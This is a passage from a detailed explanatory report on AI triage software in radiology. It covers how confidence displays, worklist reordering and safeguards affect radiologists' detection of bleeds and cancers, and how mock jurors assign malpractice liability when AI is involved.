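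With four states, the students treated a yellow alert almost like a green light, although about six of the 34 yellow containers were faulty. That was sensible under the rules, because they lost two points for either a missed fault or an unnecessary repair. A missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second look, so radiologists have reason to act on much lower probabilities. The students had also learned how often each alert was right from a practice round and from the experimenters.

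Radiologists can check an alert against the images, which these students could not do. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave some participants access to the raw data. Checking improved their decisions about alerts with both plain and graded alarms, but it made them worse at their other task only with plain alarms. This supports the part of the hypothesis about time, since people who know which alerts are doubtful can check selectively.

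Extra alert levels did not help in every experiment. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes student pilots who did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned of conflicts with other aircraft. A three-level alert was no better than a two-level one. In a later experiment with the simulated plant and 60 students, a plain alarm with a higher threshold led to fewer misses than either graded alarm. The system itself detected fewer faults, but its alarms were right 69% of the time and the students acted on all of them. Some of the benefit of grading may therefore come from a better threshold, which a hospital could choose without showing any scores.

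### Radiologists who saw probabilities

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, mentioned earlier for finding that radiologists underweight AI, is much closer to radiology practice. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The predictions were probabilities for a range of abnormalities.

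Before they started, the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and learned how the AI had performed in earlier research. They then used a slider to rate how likely each abnormality was, and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, so accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

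The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and its own by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

Radiologists did not benefit on average, but they became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that showing doubt will help most in doubtful cases. The pattern held when Agarwal and colleagues kept only the X-rays on which the specialists' verdict was clear.

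#### Too little weight, given to the wrong evidence

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist combined their own reading with the AI's prediction. In odds, their best-fitting version is:

final odds = (odds from own reading)^0.88 × (factor from the AI)^0.26

The AI's factor is the number by which its prediction multiplies the odds of disease in an average patient. If the two opinions were independent, a perfect reasoner would set both exponents to 1. An exponent of 0.26 gives the AI's evidence much less weight than it should have.

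Suppose a radiologist suspects a faint bleed on a head CT and puts the chance at 30%. In a department where 10% of patients have a bleed, the AI gives a calibrated probability of 0.6%.

odds from own reading: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
factor from the AI: (0.006 / 0.994) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.054
with full weights: 0.43 × 0.054 = 0.023, or a 2% chance
with the measured weights: 0.43^0.88 × 0.054^0.26 = 0.22, or an 18% chance

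If the bleed is real, the radiologist's reluctance to follow the AI helps the patient. But the AI has still weakened a correct suspicion, and a radiologist who acts only when they put the chance of a bleed above 20% would now dismiss it. Radiologists can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still miss more disease when it is wrong, as they did in the Nottingham and Swedish experiments.

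The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read. For example, if a harmless shadow leads the AI to estimate a 30% chance of disease, a radiologist who has already examined and dismissed the shadow learns little from that estimate but may still become more suspicious. In the experiment, AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, although correctly combining the two assessments would have lowered them.

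On a scale from 0 to 1, the radiologists' average error was 0.22. Seeing the AI's prediction increased the error by 0.042 where this mistake should have pushed them in the wrong direction, and reduced it by 0.095 where the mistake should have pushed them in the right direction without overshooting.

Middling probabilities made radiologists more suspicious, so much of the harm they caused was probably false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues' error measure counts unfounded suspicion and missed disease equally, but a triage system should give missed disease more weight. If a "near threshold" label makes radiologists somewhat too suspicious of 106 head CTs, a hospital might accept the extra suspicion to find one more bleed.

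The harm can still go beyond an extra minute of reading. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at later scans of patients whose radiologists had diagnosed a lung clot although the AI had found none. In 54% of the scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Treatment had presumably dissolved some of the clots, but others may never have existed, and those patients may have taken blood thinners unnecessarily.

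#### Limits of the experiment

Agarwal and colleagues had no group that saw only a flag, so we can't tell from their results whether probabilities are better or worse than flags. The radiologists also weren't in a hurry. They averaged 2.8 minutes per patient, compared with about 13 seconds in the earlier research on routine chest X-rays, and took slightly longer with AI than without it. At that pace, we can learn little about whether a tired radiologist would spend less time searching after seeing a low score.

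Individual results also differed from the averages, and 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin, which found that people who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more, so training might help.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analyzed the same radiologists' data and also found that they gave the AI too little weight, as did participants in a separate experiment. Its estimates suggest that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. A hospital that praises its triage software could therefore make radiologists defer more to every score it shows, including the wrong ones.

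### Scores on mammograms

Some mammography software already shows readers graded information. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tested one such product in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). The software circles suspicious soft tissue, puts diamonds around calcifications and gives marked regions a coloured score, with red for the highest. It also assigns the whole examination to a risk category, according to an image caption in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*.

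Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without AI support, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025). With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.

Low scores may have reassured readers that the remaining tissue was normal. This makes the search efficient when the AI is right, but when the AI has missed a cancer, readers spend less time looking where the cancer is. The aid in the Nottingham experiment also put scores beside its marks, and readers still found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Neither experiment tested the same marks without scores, so the scores may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

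A display that shows both a score and a verdict can send conflicting signals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of how human and AI work should fit together, radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays and could see both the AI's likelihood for each finding and a "present" or "absent" label. The label changed at a likelihood of 0.6, so a finding with a likelihood of 0.58 was labeled "absent" even though it was more likely than not to be present, according to the AI's score. A triage display could create the same conflict by showing 48% beside an unflagged case.

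RSNA reports that Gommers and colleagues are now studying whether readers should see AI information as soon as they open a case or only when they ask for it. They are also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that readers see its output only when it is likely to help. For a triage tool, this could mean hiding the score until the radiologist has searched the images. That would keep the score from influencing the search, but the radiologist could not use it to decide where to take extra care.

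### More information can speed up mistakes

Confidence is often only one part of a display, and other parts can matter more. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US doctors, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Most of the doctors were still in training. The advice was correct for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

Some of the doctors saw the AI's diagnosis with boxes around the abnormal areas. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

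| | Boxes on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Mean time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped doctors when the AI was right, but they also led doctors to accept its diagnosis more quickly whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, doctors' accuracy differed only slightly between boxes and examples. That difference could be due to chance, so boxes may not cause more errors than examples. The experiment does show that an explanation can speed up agreement without helping doctors recognize bad advice.

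The display also included a confidence score between 65% and 94%, but the researchers had drawn it at random, so wrong advice was as likely as correct advice to come with 90% confidence. The score had no measurable effect on how useful the doctors found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. A calibrated score might have more effect, because it would indicate how likely the advice was to be correct. The doctors also never saw a score below 65%, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to low confidence.

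A more recent experiment tested written explanations from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors normally use, perhaps because a familiar format seems trustworthy even when its answers are wrong. This is a reason for caution about displays that express doubt by listing alternatives, as conformal prediction does when it keeps both "bleed" and "no bleed".

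### Scores that decide how many people read a scan

Software can also use its scores to decide how many radiologists should read a scan. MASAI, a large Swedish randomized trial of breast screening, tested this and reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

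The trial randomized 105,934 women. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced the reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected at screening by 29%.

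AusDoc's headline overstates the main result. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers outside the luminal A subtype, which tends to grow slowly, and 21% fewer large tumours.

MASAI is reassuring about over-reliance in general. If low scores had made single readers much more careless, interval cancers should have become more common, because no second radiologist checked for what the first one missed. But better detection among mammograms with high scores could have offset modestly worse detection among those with low scores.

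The trial cannot show whether displaying a score helps, because the groups differed in both the number of radiologists per mammogram and the AI support they received. To isolate the effect of the display, a trial would have to keep the AI and the number of readers the same and change only what appears on the screen. The ten-point scale also worked partly like a flag, since mammograms scored 1 and 9 both went to one reader.

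#### Hybrid reading

Uncertainty-based hybrid reading gives the software more responsibility by letting it decide alone on scans where it is confident, while radiologists read the others. In the worked example, letting the software clear every head CT scored below 0.30 would give radiologists 700 fewer scans to read, but they would have no chance of finding the one bleed among them.

Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to estimate who should assess each case, given the AI's probability and the cost of radiologists' time. In most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who could not see the AI's prediction, and it was seldom a radiologist who could. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own evidence, however, a radiologist with AI would be the best choice in many more cases.

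This supports using a model's uncertainty to allocate work while hiding its prediction from the person who does the work. The argument applies only partly to triage, because a radiologist reads every study anyway. A worklist could send borderline head CTs to a neuroradiologist without showing the score, but a neuroradiologist who knew the rule would know from receiving the scan that it was borderline.

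### Percentages, categories and past errors

There are several ways to tell a radiologist about the head CT scored 0.48, one of 106 borderline studies that included four bleeds.

| Format | What the radiologist sees | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.48 | Looks like an even chance of a bleed |
| Calibrated percentage | 4% | Looks negligible, though it is six times the average for unflagged studies |
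| Category | "Near threshold" | Doesn't show how likely a bleed is |
| Doubt label | "Uncertain" | Could also describe a flagged scan scored 0.52 |
| Past results | "4 of 106 similar scans had a bleed" | Depends on only four patients |

Percentages allow the finest distinctions, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment struggled to combine them with what they had already seen. The useful percentages for unflagged studies are also all small, so a radiologist has to remember that 4% is high for this group and 0.1% is normal.

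Categories can remove that difficulty if they suit the task. The slider in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment used wording common in radiology reports and labelled any probability below 10% "highly unlikely". On that scale, the 106 borderline studies and the 700 low-scoring ones would get the same label, even though a bleed is about 26 times as common in the borderline group. A triage display would need its own categories for low probabilities.

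More categories aren't necessarily better. In the simulated plant, many students ignored the yellow alerts, in effect reducing four states to two. A single extra category for doubtful negatives is easier to remember and comes with one clear instruction, to look again.

A plain "uncertain" label doesn't suggest an answer, so it might avoid some of the false suspicion that middling probabilities caused among the radiologists. But a scan can be uncertain because it scored near the threshold, because several models disagree about it or because the patient moved. The radiologist should search harder in the first two cases and perhaps order another scan in the third, so the label should give the reason.

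Showing confidence as past results is the least misleading format, because the radiologist sees what happened to similar patients. The students in the alarm experiments knew how often each alert was right and adjusted their responses to those rates quite well. But figures drawn from routine reports would leave out the bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed.

### When is the display worth having?

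Showing confidence has no effect if it appears too late or radiologists don't look at it. The lung-clot alerts that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied often arrived too late or went unviewed. Radiologists who engaged moderately with that AI agreed with it most often, while those who engaged less or more disagreed more, so paying close attention to the AI's output does not necessarily mean deferring to it.

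If radiologists do see the confidence and respond to it, the effect on missed bleeds depends on how many of them the display marks as doubtful:

change in detection = share marked × gain − share unmarked × loss

The gain is the increase in the radiologist's detection rate for marked bleeds, and the loss is the decrease for unmarked ones. Suppose each is 20 percentage points. In the worked example, where the label marks four of the five missed bleeds:

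0.80 × 20 − 0.20 × 20 = 12 percentage points more detected

With the Würzburg share of about 15%:

0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 20 = 14 percentage points fewer detected

The same display, with the same effect on readers, would help in one hospital and harm in the other. At the Würzburg rate, a loss of 3.5 percentage points among the unmarked bleeds would cancel a 20-point gain among the marked bleeds. In the worked example, the loss would have to reach 80 points. The wording and colour of a label therefore matter less than whether the software's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong.

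The loss also depends on what radiologists believe about studies without a label. In the worked example, an unflagged study has a 0.6% chance of a bleed. If the software labelled 3% of the unflagged studies as doubtful, and these included 15% of the missed bleeds, as at Würzburg, the chance of a bleed in the rest would fall only to about 0.54%. Radiologists who knew that figure would have almost no reason to search unlabelled studies less carefully than before. Those who saw only the labels might assume that the software's result was reliable for all the other studies.

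## What else can hospitals do, and who is liable for a miss?

A confidence label helps only patients whose bleeds the software scored as doubtful. Hospitals have other safeguards that work without one. Some limit how long an unflagged study can wait, and others make a careless reading less likely or easier to catch.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving reordering off | Late reading | Flagged patients lose their earlier reading |
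| Cap on waiting | Late reading | Slightly longer waits for flagged patients |
| Threshold set on local data | Both | More false alarms or more misses |
| "Not analysed" status | Both | A change to the worklist software |
| First reading without the AI result | Careless reading | Reading time |
| Check of signed reports | Careless reading | Extra alerts |
| Audit of unflagged studies | Careless reading | Many hours of rereading |
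| Monitoring for drift | Both | Staff time |

### Limits on waiting

In the Hamburg simulation, a cap on waiting time shortened the longest waits with little effect on the average. The limit is hard to choose, however. With one radiologist, ten-minute readings and a traffic intensity of 0.8, about 24% of patients would wait more than an hour even if studies were read in order of arrival, about 7% more than two hours, and fewer than 1% more than four. A one-hour cap would therefore apply to so many studies that it would undo much of the triage, while a four-hour cap would apply only to extreme cases. A cap doesn't add reading time, so a department also needs someone to call when several studies reach the limit together.

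Hospitals can also leave AI reordering of the worklist turned off. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports on a randomized trial of more than 93,000 chest X-rays requested in primary care, at five NHS hospitals in England. El Rai and colleagues had not found a multi-site trial of this kind. Moving suspicious X-rays up the list did not shorten the time to a CT scan or to a lung cancer diagnosis, and the researchers advised against prioritization in this setting.

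An earlier reading helps only if the next step also comes sooner. The NHS requires a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and hospitals already struggle to meet that standard, so some patients whose X-rays were read earlier may have waited longer for the scan. The result doesn't carry over directly to head CTs, because an hour matters much more for a bleed than for a lung tumour.

Whether reordering is worthwhile also depends on how long the queue is. Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* reports Manoj Tanwar and Sandeep Bodduluri's argument that long worklists are becoming rarer because practices already provide round-the-clock cover. In the earlier queueing table, flagged patients in a quiet department saved less than four minutes. Sowmya Mahalingam and Melissa Davis of Yale reply that staff shortages make triage valuable and that most practices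 could accept a few false alarms. Their system for brain haemorrhage tags follow-up scans of known bleeds, which could stop an old bleed from taking priority over a new one.

### Thresholds and missing results

A hospital that keeps using the AI to reorder its worklist can choose the flagging threshold from its own scans, if the product allows it. It would run the software on several months of past scans, determine which patients had a bleed, and count the flags and misses at each possible threshold. It could then use the queueing formulas to calculate waits from the share of scans flagged. With the invented scores from the reliability table, two thresholds compare as follows (waits in minutes).

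| Threshold | Studies flagged | Bleeds missed | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 194 | 5 | 1.8 | 49 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 1 | 3.2 | 56 |

The lower threshold catches four more bleeds, but it also produces 102 more false alarms and reduces the share of flags that are correct from 49% to 33%. Many departments would probably accept that trade-off for bleeds. They might not accept it for a less urgent finding, or if flags are already wrong so often that radiologists ignore them.

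A cheaper option is to add a "not analysed" status to the worklist, which would mark any study sent to the software that still has no result after, say, five minutes. By the earlier calculation, such a study is about 16 times as likely to show a bleed as an unflagged one, so it belongs directly behind the flagged studies. The case for this status rests on that calculation, not on any trial.

Marking negative results is riskier. A German breast-screening project used software that showed a "normal" tag in the worklist and offered a separate tab of normal examinations for faster reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the examinations tagged as normal in the AI software, then switched to other software for the rest. They switched because the two programs did not share annotations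 well when colleagues met to discuss suspicious cases. But the tag had changed how they chose and grouped their work, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to account for it.

A worklist could avoid this by marking only the exceptions, such as flagged, pending and not analysed studies. Radiologists could still work out that an unmarked study was negative, but no tab would encourage them to read such studies quickly in a batch.

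### A first reading without the AI

If radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI result, a wrong result is less likely to cut their search short. *Who Goes First?* tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's likelihoods and flags from the start, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer, which they could then change.

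| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that readers reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

(The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

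Readers who answered first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The difference was clearest for flagged findings. For unflagged findings it was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. When the AI failed to flag a finding, the two groups missed it at about the same rate (27% and 25%). The experiment gives little evidence that answering first protects patients whom the software failed to flag.

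The flag itself also influenced readers, even though they could see the likelihood beside it. Among readers who saw the AI's output immediately, 20% reported findings with a likelihood just under the 60% cut-off, and 48% reported those just over it. Among readers who gave their own answer first, the figures were 25% and 40%. If a hospital moves its threshold, it may therefore change how radiologists interpret borderline images as well as when they read them.

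Readers in the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the cases where the AI had disagreed with them. Reading an image before seeing the AI's answer can therefore protect radiologists from its mistakes but also deprive them of most of its help. The participants were given no clinical history, saw one image per animal, and knew that their answers would not affect treatment, so practice in a hospital could differ.

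Later research with radiologists who treat people has not settled whether AI does less harm when they see its output after giving a first answer rather than before. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists reviewed the same 50 cases a second time, with AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a new analysis of the data, points out that this comparison combines the effect of the AI with that of a second look. The comparison therefore can't settle the question on its own.

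#### The cost in time

In *Who Goes First?*, both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, so the provisional answer added no measurable time. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled reading times from research on lung nodules in CT scans and estimated that consulting AI after a first reading added 77.5 seconds per case. The 95% confidence interval runs from 57.5 seconds saved to 212.6 seconds added, so the true effect is very uncertain. The estimate for AI shown during the reading is even less certain.

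A safeguard against careless reading can greatly lengthen waits on a busy worklist, even if it adds only a minute or so per study. If every ten-minute reading in the worked example took 77.5 seconds longer, traffic intensity would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and the average wait from 40 minutes to about 106.

Triage also makes a blind first reading hard to arrange. The hospital can hide the flag until the radiologist has drafted a conclusion, but if a routine head CT jumps to second place in the worklist, its position reveals the result. Hiding the result works better for unflagged studies, because they stay mixed with others whose results are pending. Trainees may gain the most from a blind first reading. Kocak warns that when a triage alert appears immediately, they lose the chance to practice searching images without knowing what the software found.

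### Checking signed reports

Software can instead show nothing during the reading and then compare its result with the signed report. Kocak describes a version in which a language-processing program reads the report and alerts the radiologist only if the report conflicts with the image findings. Radiologists do miss findings that such a check could catch. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an evaluation of a similar idea at two centres, cites disagreement rates of 1% to 3% among radiologists reading an everyday mix of X-rays.

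The number of alerts depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose radiologists overlook three of the 95 flagged bleeds in the worked example. The check would raise an alert for those three and for all 99 false alarms, so about one alert in 34 would find a bleed. If radiologists had already seen and rejected the flags, most of these alerts would be redundant. The check therefore suits a department that hides the flag during the first reading.

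The check does not help with the five bleeds that the software missed, because an unflagged study and a normal report agree. Setting a lower threshold for the check than for the worklist would help. At 0.30, the check would also cover the 106 borderline studies, which include four of the five bleeds. If radiologists had reported two of those four, the other 104 studies would need another look, which could catch the remaining two. At a minute each, this would take under two hours per 1,000 studies. The check would still not cover the fifth bleed, which scored below 0.30.

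### Why audits of unflagged studies are hard

In an audit, a second radiologist rereads a sample of unflagged studies to find what the software and the first reader missed. A random sample of 100 unflagged studies from the worked example contains an average of 0.6 studies that the software missed (100 × 5 / 806), and slightly more than half of such samples contain none.

Finding no bleeds in 100 studies is therefore weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the 806 unflagged studies would contain 24 missed bleeds, and the software's sensitivity would be 80% instead of 95%.

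The sample has to be much larger to be informative:

at least one miss, with 95% probability: about 480 unflagged studies
miss rate known to within about half its value: about 2,600 unflagged studies

Even at two minutes each, 2,600 studies would take nearly 90 hours. The auditor is also prone to the prevalence effect, since almost every image is normal. Mixing in some scans with known bleeds would counter this and show how many of those bleeds the auditor misses. The auditor should not see the first report or the AI result.

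Targeted samples find more misses for the same effort, though each has a blind spot.

- **Reports that mention a bleed in an unflagged study.** A text search finds every software miss that the radiologist caught, without any rereading. It can't find the bleeds that both missed.
- **Borderline scores.** In the worked example, 100 of the borderline studies would contain nearly four of the software's misses instead of 0.6. At Würzburg, most missed bleeds did not have doubtful scores.
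- **Patients who come back.** In the pulmonary embolism research, 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report. If the later scan shows a clot, someone can reopen the first. Patients who died or went to another hospital would not appear.

A small random sample is still worth adding, because only a random sample can reveal kinds of misses that nobody thought to look for. A department can measure late reading from the times in its image archive, without rereading any scans.

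### Monitoring for drift

The easiest number to track is the share of studies the software flags, which should be about 19.4% in the worked example. With 1,000 studies a month, that share would usually vary between 17% and 22% by chance alone. A new scanner that caused many false alarms would soon push it above that range.

A loss of sensitivity would be hard to detect from the share of studies the software flags. If the software began to miss 15 bleeds a month instead of five, that share would fall only from 19.4% to 18.4%, which looks like ordinary variation. The monthly number of unflagged studies in which radiologists reported a bleed would triple, provided that they kept finding the bleeds. A department should track both numbers and set new baselines after a software update.

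Radiology societies support this kind of work in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. They also note that recent research casts doubt on the premise that radiologists and AI will catch each other's errors. This matters because hospitals often treat the radiologist's reading as the safeguard against a missed flag. Kocak also recommends formal governance, continuous surveillance of products in use, and AI training for the whole radiology team. These recommendations are sensible but rest mostly on expert judgement, and neither source provides a trial showing that monitored departments miss fewer findings.

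### How mock jurors judge a miss

Legal risk affects which safeguards hospitals adopt and how radiologists respond to a flag. Michael Bernstein, whose chest X-ray experiment came up earlier, and his colleagues have tested how ordinary people judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment, in which more than 1,300 people read about two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. In the other, a missed abnormality in the chest delayed treatment and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about the AI.

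| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong, which is 0.6% in the worked example. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and are more forgiving of a radiologist once they know that the AI makes mistakes. A hospital that audits its unflagged studies could give a court its own figure instead of the manufacturer's. The audit could also count against the hospital if it revealed a problem and the hospital did nothing.

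In the second experiment, the AI had correctly flagged a head CT, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the flag, and missed the bleed both times.

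In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when there were two. The difference of about 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figures give 41%. Adding a first reading without AI brought judgements back to about the level of the case with no AI.

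It is unclear whether jurors rewarded the independent opinion or the extra effort. The result also comes from a case in which the AI flagged the scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too. Bernstein told AJMC that each practice would have to weigh the lower legal risk against the longer reading time.

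#### Incentives for radiologists

Together, these judgements encourage radiologists to agree with the software. Rejecting a correct flag carries the most legal risk, while missing a bleed that the software also missed carries somewhat less risk than missing it with no AI involved. Legal caution, like automation bias, therefore pushes radiologists to take extra care with flagged studies and worry less about unflagged ones.

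In the teleradiology survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of 65 respondents (32.3%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, readers wrongly recommended a follow-up CT in 86.0% of the cases with a false alarm when they believed the AI results would stay on file, and in 80.5% in a session where they were told the results would not be saved. Deleting the results is a poor remedy, because a hospital needs them for every audit described above. Penn State quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying that defensive agreement with the AI also causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

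### Mock verdicts and the law

Mock jurors' answers are not legal rules. The participants read a short account online, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. They decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, which the researchers explained as the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. A patient usually has to prove more than a breach of that duty. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review focused on Romania, lists harm, fault and a clear causal link between them. The experiments are still useful to lawyers because most malpractice cases settle out of court and their details stay private.

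*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* found that 2,000 US adults judged doctors less harshly for accepting an AI's recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to countries where court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, determine liability. Both papers studied treatment advice. A missing triage flag is not a recommendation, so a radiologist could hardly defend a careless reading by claiming to have followed it.

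#### Who answers for a delayed study?

None of the mock-juror experiments covers a case in which the software fails to flag a scan with a bleed, flagged studies keep going ahead of it, and a radiologist opens the scan three hours later and finds the bleed at once. The radiologist in this case read the scan correctly and may have had no say in its place on the list. In the debate that Radiology Business reports, Tanwar and Bodduluri say it is complicated to divide responsibility between the practitioner, the institution and the manufacturer when software fails to flag an urgent case.

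The hospital seems the most natural defendant, since it chose the software, the staffing and whether to limit how long a scan can wait. A manufacturer might be liable if the product was defective or performed worse than described in its labelling. But *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a paper on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be responsible for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The law on delays caused by triage software appears unsettled.

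Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In the worked example, triage makes an unflagged patient wait nine minutes longer on average, and few experts could say that nine minutes changed the outcome of a bleed. A delay of several hours would be easier to link to harm, but the patient would have waited some of that time even if studies were read in order of arrival. Neither side can show how much of the wait the software caused unless the hospital records when each study arrived, when its AI result came back and which studies were moved ahead of it.
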